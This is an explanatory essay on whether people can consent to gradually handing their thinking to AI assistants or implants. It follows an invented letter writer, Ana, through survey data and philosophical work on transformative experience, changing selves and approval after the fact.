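# Consent and identity change when people gradually integrate with AI

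## Gradual reliance on AI and what consent would have to cover

In gradual integration with AI, a person hands parts of their thinking to AI systems a little at a time. An assistant may start with reminders, then write drafts, give advice and make some decisions. A few people also have brain implants that read or stimulate nerve cells. People usually welcome each step, but over months or years the steps can change what they can do and what they believe, want or care about, and they may approve of the result because of that change. Philosophers, doctors and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can consent to this process, and about the sense in which the person at the end is still themselves.

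Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, calculator or spelling checker, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Delegation means letting an AI system make a judgement or take an action that would otherwise have been the person's, such as choosing which invitations to decline.

The worry about relying on a tool goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as an elixir of memory, and Thamus answers that people will come to depend on it and that it will only remind them of things. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) retell the story in *The Intercepted Self* and add that hardly anyone now regards writing as a danger and that much of what counts as knowledge rests on it. Thamus may still have been right about memory, since people can lose an ability and gain more than they lost.

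### Assistants and implants

Most people who integrate with AI do it through an assistant. Schiller and colleagues use Iason Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an assistant as an artificial agent that a person addresses in ordinary language, and that plans and carries out actions on the person's behalf, in line with the person's expectations. This last condition means that the assistant should avoid any strategy its user would think improbable, so that its actions never surprise the user.

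Schiller and colleagues use Apple's plans for its assistant Siri as an example. A person asks when to leave for the next meeting, and the assistant works out which meeting, finds the address in an email and estimates the journey time. The person no longer opens the calendar, the inbox or the map. Schiller and colleagues call this interception, because the system anticipates a person's initiatives as well as carrying out requests. A human secretary does much the same but has their own point of view, whereas the assistant exists only in relation to its user's affairs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *The work now within reach* that it expects its agents to get to know users better as people, both at work and in private life.

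People can also integrate with AI through surgery. A brain–computer interface (BCI) reads brain activity and passes it to a computer, which sometimes returns advice or stimulation. With one, a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends current through implanted electrodes to a chosen part of the brain, often to control the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Some newer stimulators read the brain's signals and adjust the current automatically. Few people have such devices, and nearly all of them are ill. Their cases are relevant here because some have described feeling like a different person afterwards, and because a doctor can turn a stimulator down and see what happens, which nobody can do with the effects of using an assistant for five years.

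### How many people use AI every day

About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily: 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly. Another 25% use one less often, and 51% never do (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew also reports, in *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), that 34% of people aged 30 to 49 use a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over.

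Most of this use is mundane. About four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work, and one in ten adults uses them for emotional support. People can also use AI heavily without being enthusiastic about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to affect them badly over the next twenty years. Evidently, many people gradually adopt AI while expecting some harm from the overall result.

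*Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The March figure is a third of Pew's from a few weeks earlier, a gap far too wide to be sampling error. The gap is probably because counting days is a stricter test than asking people whether they use AI daily. The rise within one series is more reliable than either poll's level. Daily use at work was similar. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026. The share was 44% in the technology industry.

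Figures from outside the United States are older. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers six countries, where weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of people in 2024 to 34% in 2025. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

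User counts show how widespread reliance on AI is, but little about how it deepens. OpenAI reports that people on individual plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many distinct tasks. If the comparison covers only people who stayed, part of the growth reflects who stopped using it. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages seek advice or information and 40% ask the model to perform a task.

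*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults. A fifth of them said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The survey's findings on editing are more relevant to gradual reliance. People used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and they substantially reworked or redid 5%.

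### Ana's letters

To keep the issues separate, this section uses an invented person, Ana, who writes personal letters to friends and family. Over a couple of years, she hands this writing over to an AI assistant in five steps.

| Step | What the assistant takes over | What Ana still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling | Writes the letter |
| 2 | Phrasing | Writes it roughly and accepts better wordings |
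| 3 | First drafts | States the message and revises the draft |
| 4 | What to say | Names the recipient and approves the letter |
| 5 | Whom to write to | Approves |

At the end she is content. Nobody lied to her, and she could have stopped at any point.

Step one is offloading, step four is delegation, and step three could be either, depending on how much Ana changes the draft. If she rewrites it, she is still deciding what the letter should be, but if she only moves a comma before sending it, she has mostly left that decision to the AI. Workers in Epoch AI's survey barely changed two-thirds of outputs, which suggests that light editing is more common, at least in office work.

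### What can change, and whether she is still Ana

By the end, four things about Ana could have changed: her abilities, beliefs, preferences and values. Her abilities are what she can do, measured by unaided performance, meaning how well she does a task without the AI. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true. For instance, she may now think her brother likes short letters because the assistant told her so. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it may be shallow or short-lived, as when she comes to like the assistant's phrasing better than her own. A value is a lasting principle or concern by which a person judges many situations. Suppose Ana used to hold that a letter to someone in mourning should take the writer some effort, and held the same about visits and gifts. Losing that conviction would be a much bigger change than coming to prefer different phrasing.

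A person's abilities and values can change separately. If Ana loses the ability to write a hard letter but still values writing it herself, she will notice the loss and mind it. She might instead keep the ability but stop caring whether she writes the letter herself. A test of her writing would not detect that change, and she would have no complaint about it.

Research on AI safety has paid little attention even to abilities, the easiest of the four to measure. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) defines over-reliance as excessive dependence on AI assistants and treats deskilling, the decline of skills that people no longer practise, as one of its results. A keyword search of the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health and none on deskilling. Such a search misses work that uses other terms,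 and experiments have measured what people can do after using AI, but the imbalance is too large for these omissions to explain.

In one sense, Ana is obviously still the same person. She has the same body, remembers her childhood and still owes the money she borrowed. Philosophers call this numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual over time. The philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between psychological connectedness and continuity explains why gradual change preserves it. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Ana in any given week is strongly connected to Ana the week before, so continuity holds however many weeks pass. But few direct links may remain between Ana at step one and Ana at step five.

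The other sense of identity is being the same sort of person, with the character and commitments that Ana and her friends would recognise as hers. Changing in small steps does not protect identity in this sense. Identity drift is cumulative change in values, abilities or self-understanding through steps that the person did not choose as changes to who they are. Ana chose better spelling and then better phrasing, but she never chose to become someone who relies on a machine to keep up her friendships.

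Schiller and colleagues defend a relational view of the self, on which Ana was never a finished person who only then began dealing with friends, tools and institutions. Her preferences arose from such dealings, so distance from her starting point cannot by itself count as damage. That seems right, and it means that we can't object to the assistant merely because it has changed her. But some changes can still be better than others, as Schiller and colleagues agree, so we still need to tell them apart.

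An endorsed change is one that the person approves of, and it matters a good deal whether they approve before or after it happens. Ana approved of the steps as a whole only after she had taken them. Value loss is a change after which a person no longer cares about, or can no longer act on, something they had reason to keep. Whether Ana has suffered value loss depends on whether she had reason to keep writing her own letters. Her contentment is some evidence about this, but the process that changed her may also have shaped her contentment.

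### Four conditions under strain

The usual test of consent comes from medicine and research ethics. The person must have and understand the relevant information, be competent to weigh it, decide voluntarily, and remain free to withdraw. This test developed around operations and drug trials, where someone proposes a specific intervention at a specific time.

Asking for consent is reasonable when a company can shape so many people through an AI assistant, even if consent turns out to be hard to obtain. Marriage and ten years in one profession also change people gradually, and nobody formally consents to the cumulative change. But a spouse changes too, and can object. A company can alter an assistant for all its users at once, and Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic incentive for companies to encourage people to disengage.

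The first difficulty is deciding when to ask for consent. An implant patient signs a form before surgery, though doctors go on adjusting the current for months afterwards. Ana came to rely on her assistant in small steps, with no comparable moment. According to Schiller and colleagues, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant might propose a new way of acting, provided that it asks permission. Suppose Ana's assistant always asked. She would have agreed to five small extensions of what she already allowed without ever being asked whether she wanted software to run her correspondence. Asking about all five steps at the start would not obviously have been better, because she would probably have dismissed the idea while knowing very little about what she was refusing.

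A company can describe a feature to Ana but cannot tell her how it will affect her, because nobody knows. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model remembered earlier conversations for some participants, had a profile drawn from a questionnaire for others, and had no personal information for the rest. Personalisation made some difference to how people sought advice and shared information, but their sense of how competent, useful and close the model was shifted mainly through repeated exposure. A consent notice about the memory feature would have missed the main cause of that shift. The study did not measure lasting changes in values, and five days of paid conversation on set topics differ greatly from years of voluntary use. Still, if the change comes from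 returning every day, there is no particular feature to disclose. Ana also lacked some information that nobody could have given her. Philosophers call an experience transformative when it teaches a person something they could not have known beforehand and also alters their core preferences.

The standard for competence is deliberately low. An adult must be able to understand and weigh a choice, but need not choose well. Ana meets this standard throughout. But she judges whether to hand over the content of her letters by her sense of what makes a good letter, which she developed by writing them. If that sense fades from lack of practice, she will have less of it to judge with at step five than she had at step one.

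Nobody coerces her, either. Pressure is easier to find at work. Gallup reports that employees at firms with AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently if they strongly agree that their manager supports it, though managers may also support AI more where it is already going well. In Ana's case, the assistant itself influences her. By step four she takes its advice on what to say, so she already trusts it when it suggests that it might also choose the recipients. Requiring an assistant to keep to its user's expectations does little to protect her, because her expectations shift to match what it did last month, and a proposal that would have startled her in the first year seems ordinary by the second.

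Freedom to withdraw is useful only if a person can reverse the change and wants to. Ana can cancel her subscription at any time, but if she has forgotten how to begin a difficult letter, or which cousins she used to write to without prompting, cancelling won't immediately bring that back. She could relearn it with some effort. But she would have to notice that something had gone wrong before she used her right to withdraw, and she is content, so she has no complaint that would lead her to use it.

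## Choosing a change whose result cannot be foreseen

If Ana's assistant had offered her all five steps on the first day, she would have had to decide without knowing what life at step five was like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot rationally make such a choice the way they usually try to, by imagining the new life and asking whether they would like it. Paul's main example is having a first child, so most of the debate has been about parents.

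### Paul's argument

On the standard account of rational choice, a person lists the possible outcomes of each option and judges how likely and how good each one is. They multiply each outcome's probability by its value, or utility, and add up the results to get the option's expected value. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected value. A bet with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 has an expected value of 0.5 × $105 − 0.5 × $100 = $2.50, which is better than the $0 from not betting. People rarely have exact figures for their own lives, and Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, allows them rough ones, but they need at least those to make the calculation.

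Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show how a value can be missing altogether. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science can teach about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. She could not have known beforehand whether she would find it delightful or terrifying, or how strongly she would feel. Paul calls this kind of discovery the epistemic half of a transformative experience. The personal half is a change in core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time usually involves only the epistemic half, since it rarely changes anyone's character. Paul thinks that having a first child involves both halves for most people.

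The argument starts from the premise that people decide whether to have children by asking what being a parent would be like for them, and that the answer makes up a large part of the outcome's value. Someone without children cannot know the answer, so they cannot calculate that value. They might guess correctly, but they would have no evidence for the guess. The argument concludes that choosing to have a child on this basis is not rational. Choosing to stay childless because one expects to dislike parenthood is not rational either, since that comparison needs the same missing value.

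Choosing is easier when only the probabilities are unknown. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can follow the maximin rule and order the steak, because its worst outcome is the least bad. A bolder diner can follow the maximax rule and choose the dish with the best possible outcome. Both rules require knowing how good or bad each outcome would be, so neither helps when those values are unknown. Paul argues that listing the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" doesn't help either, because one would still need to know how delicious or how disgusting.

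A person could instead ignore how they imagine the future and decide by statistics. The studies Paul reviews are mixed, but many suggest that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives. On that evidence, a woman should not have children even if she has always wanted them, and if the averages were reversed, she should have a child even if she had always dreaded motherhood. Paul finds it bizarre that the woman's own feelings should have no bearing on the decision. This leaves people able to choose rationally only if they disregard how they imagine their own future.

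This conclusion applies only to choices that people base on what an experience will be like. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, identifies the assumptions behind it. Paul assumes that decision theory guides deliberation using values really present in people's minds, that the felt quality of an outcome matters to the decision, and that people must discover this quality by imagining the outcome. Many economists reject the first assumption. They treat utilities as a summary of consistent preferences, so for them no utility value is missing. That is little help to someone like Ana, who would be trying to work out what to prefer.

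### Attempts to supply the missing value

New experiences often resemble old ones. Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, imagines that Mary's room is pink. Mary has still never seen red, but she has seen a reddish colour and knows whether she enjoys it. Krishnamurthy argues that most people considering having children are in a similar position, because parenthood is a bundle of experiences, many of which they have already had, such as holding a newborn or looking after someone who needs them. Elizabeth Harman likewise points to people who have cared for a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*.

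Paul answers that looking after other people's children is different in kind from having one's own. Paul adds that if Harman's earlier experience did teach her enough, parenthood was not transformative for her, because she had already been through the relevant transformation. This reply protects the argument but makes it harder to apply, since we would need to know a person's history to tell whether a choice was transformative for them. Krishnamurthy also warns against relying too heavily on uniqueness, since people can choose ice cream rationally even though nobody has eaten chocolate ice cream on this day in this mood.

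Ana could have formed a rough idea of life at step five from similar things she already knew, which would have helped her quite a lot. She has probably sent printed cards with only her signature on them, and she may know a couple in which one partner remembers all the birthdays.

Amy Kind, a philosopher who works on imagination, thinks that the difference between imaginable and unimaginable experiences is one of degree. Someone can imagine an afternoon of babysitting and gradually extend it to imagine being a parent, and some people are better at this than others. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, agrees that practice helps, but not that it is enough to know what such an experience is like. Someone who has seen a film about the Vietnam War still does not know what fighting in it was like. Both may be right, because roughly estimating how good or bad an experience would be requires much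 less than knowing what it is like. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This weakens the case for treating transformative choices as special, although people might be bad at predicting both.

A person might also know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. The philosophers Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* that even if parenthood were unimaginable, a woman could rationally rely on what other people tell her about the value of their lives.

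The philosopher Sarah Moss favours Paul on this point, because she holds that people don't know their own chances from a group's statistics if they may belong to an exceptional subgroup. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, so a pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. But if only 10% of those who decline an epidural say so, and she hasn't decided whether to have one, she doesn't know that her chance is 50%. Ana would face the same difficulty with a survey of contented users. If most of them had never cared about writing letters, their contentment would be a poor guide for someone who had. Still, people often act sensibly on evidence that falls short of knowledge, so Moss's condition doesn't make such a survey worthless.

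Paul has a different reason for not letting testimony settle the decision. Paul grants that experts may be able to predict what will make a person happy, but a transformative choice is also about what kind of person to be, and people should decide that for themselves. A woman might authentically refuse to have children because she prefers to remain as she is, even if she would be happier with them. If she does choose to have a child, Paul thinks it should be because she wants to discover who she will become.

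This proposal, known as the revelatory account, has little support. According to Villiger, critics point out that if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh everything else, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. The wish to discover something new also can't settle a choice between two unfamiliar lives, such as emigrating and becoming a parent. And curiosity is a questionable reason for having a child. Ana's brother might similarly doubt that curiosity about the effect on a family is a good reason to let software write the letters.

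Together, the replies make it plausible that Ana could have estimated roughly how life with the assistant would feel. But they do not settle whose preferences should determine how good that life would be. Ana at step five would judge it by preferences she did not have at the beginning.

### Changes that nobody decides on

Ana never faced the whole choice at once. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit observed that people often change their lives this way. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. A shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes just picks one, because deliberating over such a small decision would be silly (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). People make middle-sized decisions by comparing the options. Big decisions change the person who makes them and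 are hard or impossible to reverse.

In Ullmann-Margalit's terms, a person opts when they make a big decision knowing that it is one, and remain aware of the life they turned down. Someone converts when a new outlook overtakes them, as in a religious conversion or a sudden commitment to communism. A person drifts when they make only small decisions and later realise that these added up to a big one, as Ana did.

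In a footnote, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. Unlike Ana, he knew what he was risking, and he had a meta-preference (a preference about which preferences to have) against acquiring his friends' preferences. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks who can say whether he chose correctly.

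Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can make a big decision rationally, but thinks people can make one reasonably if they make the change less abrupt and keep a way back. For example, a couple can live together before they marry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether each small step could be rational even though making the whole change at once is not. Ana's case suggests that small steps are not enough. Living together works as a trial because the couple keep in mind that they are deciding whether to marry. Ana had no such decision in mind, and judged each step from where the previous one had left her.

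Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, think that the focus on decisions misrepresents most people's lives. Paul's typical chooser has time, money and freedom to deliberate, whereas many people are changed by illness, accidents and war they did not choose. Someone who runs into the road to save a child, and loses the use of her legs, chose the rescue but not the disability. They also argue that ordinary experiences can add up to transform a person. They describe a white person living in a mostly non-white neighbourhood who repeatedly sees officials dismiss the neighbours and police treat local teenagers roughly. Through the accumulation of these incidents, rather than any single one, the resident comes to see racism in what had looked like isolated mishaps.

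Carel and Kidd's account risks being too broad, because it counts almost any new knowledge or updated preference as a small transformation, which would mean everyone is transforming all the time. The total must matter more than the individual changes, and Villiger lists when a change becomes transformative as an open question. Carel and Kidd are more helpful on how a transformation can be good in one way and bad in another. After a religious experience, the mathematician Blaise Pascal renounced much of his intellectual work and thought himself better for it. Ana may likewise have become more content while losing some understanding of her grieving friend and of how to write to them.

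Slow change may seem easier to consent to. Villiger describes a debate about psychedelic therapy, which can quickly alter a patient's values and personality. Some ethicists doubt that patients can give informed consent to it, although people generally accept consent to psychotherapy, which can also change a person, but slowly. The difference in speed might justify this, but a psychotherapy patient also knows that change is the purpose and regularly discusses it with someone. Ana's change was slow too, but she had neither advantage.

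### How well people predict their own change

Ana might have taken more care if she had expected to change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied such expectations in more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Participants described their current personality, values or preferences. Some then answered as they would have done ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. Across the age range, people predicted less change for the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the last one.

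A smaller experiment, with 170 people, measured this in dollars. Some participants said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, and the average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week, and the average was $80.

The main comparison sets one group's forecasts against another group's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality, using a survey that had measured more than 3,000 American adults twice, about ten years apart. The remembered changes were close to the measured ones, while the predicted changes were too small. They had no equivalent check for values, which matter more in Ana's case. Critics have objected that people can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Their best guess for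 each answer may then be their present answer, so they appear to predict no change at all. The concert prices are less open to this objection, because someone who expected their tastes to change in an unknown direction should still pay less for a distant concert. It is reasonable to conclude that people often plan as if their present tastes will last, but the studies are a poor guide to how much they underestimate changes in their values.

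### Working towards values one does not yet have

Some people expect their values to change and try to bring the change about, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Someone who takes up wine tasting may at first find that all the wines taste alike. She can't act on a love of fine wine that she doesn't yet have, but she suspects there is something to appreciate and lets a teacher correct her. Callard says she acts on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at a good she so far understands only vaguely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such reasons let Callard explain why someone might rationally choose one unfamiliar life over another, which curiosity alone could not explain. Callard also thinks parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, since many people spend a long time thinking and learning about it before they decide.

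Aspiration can be as gradual as drift. A draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes an invented man called Giang, who values seriousness and cannot see the point of frivolity, but would like to value it a little more. He expects that if he spends time with his friend Gail, who seems to have the balance right, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. Like Ana, he would change in small steps, each of which might make the next more attractive, but he would choose them in order to change himself. After a year, he could ask whether he was closer to Gail's balance or had merely become flippant.

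Ana had no such aim. If she had wanted to write better letters of condolence, she might have compared the assistant's drafts with her own and tried to work out why some were better. She could have done this with the same software, and a record of which drafts she accepted might not show whether she had that aim. Asking her what she was trying to get better at would be more informative.

Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good result. A recruit to a cult may also work towards values he only dimly understands, guided by people who already hold them. Callard's account explains how a person can rationally pursue a change without being able to foresee its result, but it doesn't establish whether the value was worth acquiring.

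### Giving weight to past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to account for changing values when calculating which option to choose. In an invented example from Pettigrew's draft, Aneri must choose whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. Given her present values, police work would frustrate her because it allows so little self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Her present and future values therefore favour different jobs.

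Simply following one's future values does not solve the problem, because those values may oppose whichever option one chooses. Another character, Cheragh, could write a novel that meets her current literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. As he puts it in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the current self temporarily has the power to decide for the group. It should take account of future selves because they will live with the results, and perhaps of past selves if it benefits from sacrifices they made. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains how the calculation works. Each outcome *o*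 receives a group utility:

U(*o*) = w₁u₁(*o*) + w₂u₂(*o*) + … + wₙuₙ(*o*)

Here u₁(*o*) is how good the first self considers the outcome, w₁ is the weight given to that self, and so on, with the weights adding up to 1. The person then calculates expected value as usual, using these group utilities and their current probability estimates. If they are unsure what they will value later, they can include that uncertainty too, based on how often similar people's preferences change and in what direction.

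These numbers for Ana are illustrative. Stage 0 is her life before the assistant, and stage 5 is her life after all five steps. At stage *k*, she rates her own stage at 8 + 0.2*k*, so her satisfaction rises slightly with each stage. She rates a later stage *j* lower than her own by 0.2(*j* − *k*)². At stage 0, she therefore gives 8 to her present life, 7.8 to stage 1 and only 3 to stage 5. When she reaches stage 5, she gives it 9.

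Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.4 to her current self and 0.6 to the self who will live with the result. If she stays at stage 0, both selves have the same values, so staying scores 8. Taking the first step scores 0.4 × 7.8 + 0.6 × 8.2 = 8.04. Each later step also gains 0.04 over staying put, so she takes all five. But if she considers the whole jump from stage 0 to stage 5 at the start, it scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6, which is below the 8 for staying, so she would refuse it even though she would accept each step separately.

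This happens because Ana's disapproval grows with the square of the number of stages she moves at once. When she moves one stage at a time, each current self marks the next stage down by 0.2, for a total of 1 over five steps. When she considers the whole jump, her first self marks stage 5 down by 5. If her disapproval grew by 0.2 per stage, the jump would score 8.2 and she would accept it too. The example therefore assumes that Ana minds one large change much more than a series of small ones.

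Now suppose the self at stage 0 keeps a weight of 0.05 throughout, while the current self has 0.4 and the next self has 0.55. At the first step, the self at stage 0 is also the current self, so its total weight is 0.45.

| Step | Score if Ana stays | Score if she takes it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: spelling | 8.00 | 8.02 | +0.02 |
| 2: phrasing | 8.18 | 8.18 | 0 |
| 3: first drafts | 8.34 | 8.32 | −0.02 |

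The first self's rating drops by 0.2 at the first step, 0.6 at the second and 1.0 at the third. Even if that rating has only a small weight, these growing losses soon cancel the gains. Ana accepts help with spelling, has no reason to prefer accepting or refusing help with phrasing, and stops before the assistant writes her first drafts. She might justify the weight on Pettigrew's grounds, since she still benefits from friendships that her earlier self worked to maintain.

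Paul objects to Pettigrew's approach because she thinks people should not treat their future selves as if they were other people. When Ana thinks about her future, she wants to know how she will live, and she may not see herself as a representative balancing the interests of several parties. Paul also questions whether we can compare utilities between selves. Pettigrew suggests a way to match their scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its success as an open question. Ana's decision depends on this comparison. She may rate stage 1 at 8.2 only because she has started to give higher ratings, even though she is no more satisfied than she was at stage 0. If we correct that rating to 8, the first step in the original calculation scores 0.4 × 7.8 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.92, and she should refuse it.

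Burri argues that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance, because rationality alone requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to 1. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that after retiring he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for people to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to their present one, which favours the donation. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda wants the portraits now but will later prefer to give the money away, so the same reasoning favours the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory permits this, but she has to decide for herself which values are better. Burri still recommends the book, and doubts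 that any work in decision theory could do much better.

Ana's result is just as sensitive to the weights. In the version with two selves, she would refuse even the first step if she gave her current self more than half the weight. Giving the first self a lasting weight isn't always good either, because with the same numbers, a man gradually losing a prejudice he grew up with would also stop after a step or two.

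## Why approving of a change afterwards does not settle the matter

Ana is content at step five, and the easiest way to judge what has happened to her is to take her word for it. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar rule for governments that nudge people. To nudge people is to steer their choice by how the options are presented, without removing any. A library cafeteria might list its healthier dishes first, because customers tend to choose what they see first. Under their rule, a nudge is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

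### Asking people whether they are glad

A survey is not enough to apply the rule. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that we have to imagine what people would say after the nudge if they had unlimited time, all the relevant evidence and no biases or errors of reasoning. We should also ask whether they are glad to have been nudged, since they may like the result and still resent the nudge. Ana is glad that her letters go out, but she might feel differently about the evening when the assistant suggested choosing the recipients too.

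Someone also has to decide which habits of thought count as errors. Pettigrew's example is a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The worker would be glad of a nudge to pay more if we first removed their very low concern for their old age as irrational, but not if we left it alone as a legitimate outlook. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the nudged person's own view of what is rational. In Ana's case, that probably means treating her liking for convenience as a preference to respect.

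A nudge that changes what people value poses a more serious difficulty. Pettigrew credits L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself with this objection, and illustrates it with someone who prefers to remain childless until a government nudge leads them to adopt. They bond with the child and are glad of the nudge, but only because it gave them the values by which they judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people might be happy with a life-changing choice either way, in which case the rule favours neither option. Ana, for example, might have been just as content if she had stopped at spelling. Paul and Sunstein think that measures of welfare might settle such cases, although the two lives may be hard to compare.

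Pettigrew shows that requiring approval both before and after a change isn't enough. Imagine a woman who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she has a child, she will value the two lives at 12 and 8. She prefers parenthood at both times, so nudging her towards it passes the test. Yet she ends up with a life she values at 12, when without a child she would have had one she valued at 120.

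Pettigrew therefore applies the test to the weighted sums of past, present and future utilities from the previous section. A nudge is legitimate if those sums favour it both before and after the nudge. If the woman gives her current self three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining childless scores 120, so nobody should nudge her to have a child.

The reluctant adopter values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. By the same calculation, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining childless, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge this person after all. If they would value parenthood at only 20 after adopting, it would score 11 and the nudge would be illegitimate. So the more enthusiastic an influence makes people about the result, the more easily it passes, which is awkward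 for a test meant to detect influences that produce their own approval. People can protect themselves by giving little weight to a future self whose values seem alien, because Pettigrew's test uses the weights they choose. But Pettigrew admits that outsiders would struggle to discover these weights and that many people have never set them.

We also have to decide what counts as one nudge. In the two-self calculation from the previous section, Ana would accept each step on its own but refuse all five at once. A company that wanted its assistant to pass would prefer to have each suggestion judged separately.

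### When being glad is reasonable but proves little

People also reason this way about their own choices. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening to work on a paper instead of going to a film, because she will be glad of it the next day. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could also correctly predict that if she had a baby now, she would love the child and not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should still wait.

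If a drug made people delighted with terrible choices, we could ignore their delight because it would be unreasonable. The young mother's attitude, by contrast, is reasonable. Her love for a particular child can justify her in preferring the life she has, even if waiting would have made her life go much better. At fourteen she doesn't yet love that child, so she has no such justification. Harman concludes that people need not adopt a preference now just because they will reasonably hold it later. Being glad later is useful evidence only when it indicates that the choice was best in ways the person already has reason to care about.

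Suppose Ana's assistant suggested that she write to a cousin she had lost touch with, and she and her cousin have since become close. She can reasonably be glad of everything that led to this friendship, but that doesn't show she was right to let software choose her correspondents. Harman has another example that involves character more directly. Someone who likes challenging authority expects that joining the Army Reserves would make them tougher and more obedient, and that they would come to value both traits. Harman rejects this as a reason to enlist but acknowledges that the mistake is less obvious in this case.

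*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) considers people who choose on someone else's behalf, which is closer to the position of the company that designs Ana's assistant. Howard retells a story about an old French clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard rejects Harman's view, from another example, that being deaf is worse than being hearing, and so looks for an explanation of the mistake that doesn't depend on ranking lives. The mistake is to consider only how the person would feel after one of the possible choices. The father should also have asked how his son would feel if he left his legs alone, and the boy would almost certainly not have grown up wishing that someone had broken them.

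The relevant comparison for Ana is a life in which she kept writing. If she would have been content in both lives, her contentment gives no reason to prefer either. Nobody can observe the life she didn't lead, but researchers could interview similar people who used AI only to correct their spelling.

### Whether the preference is her own

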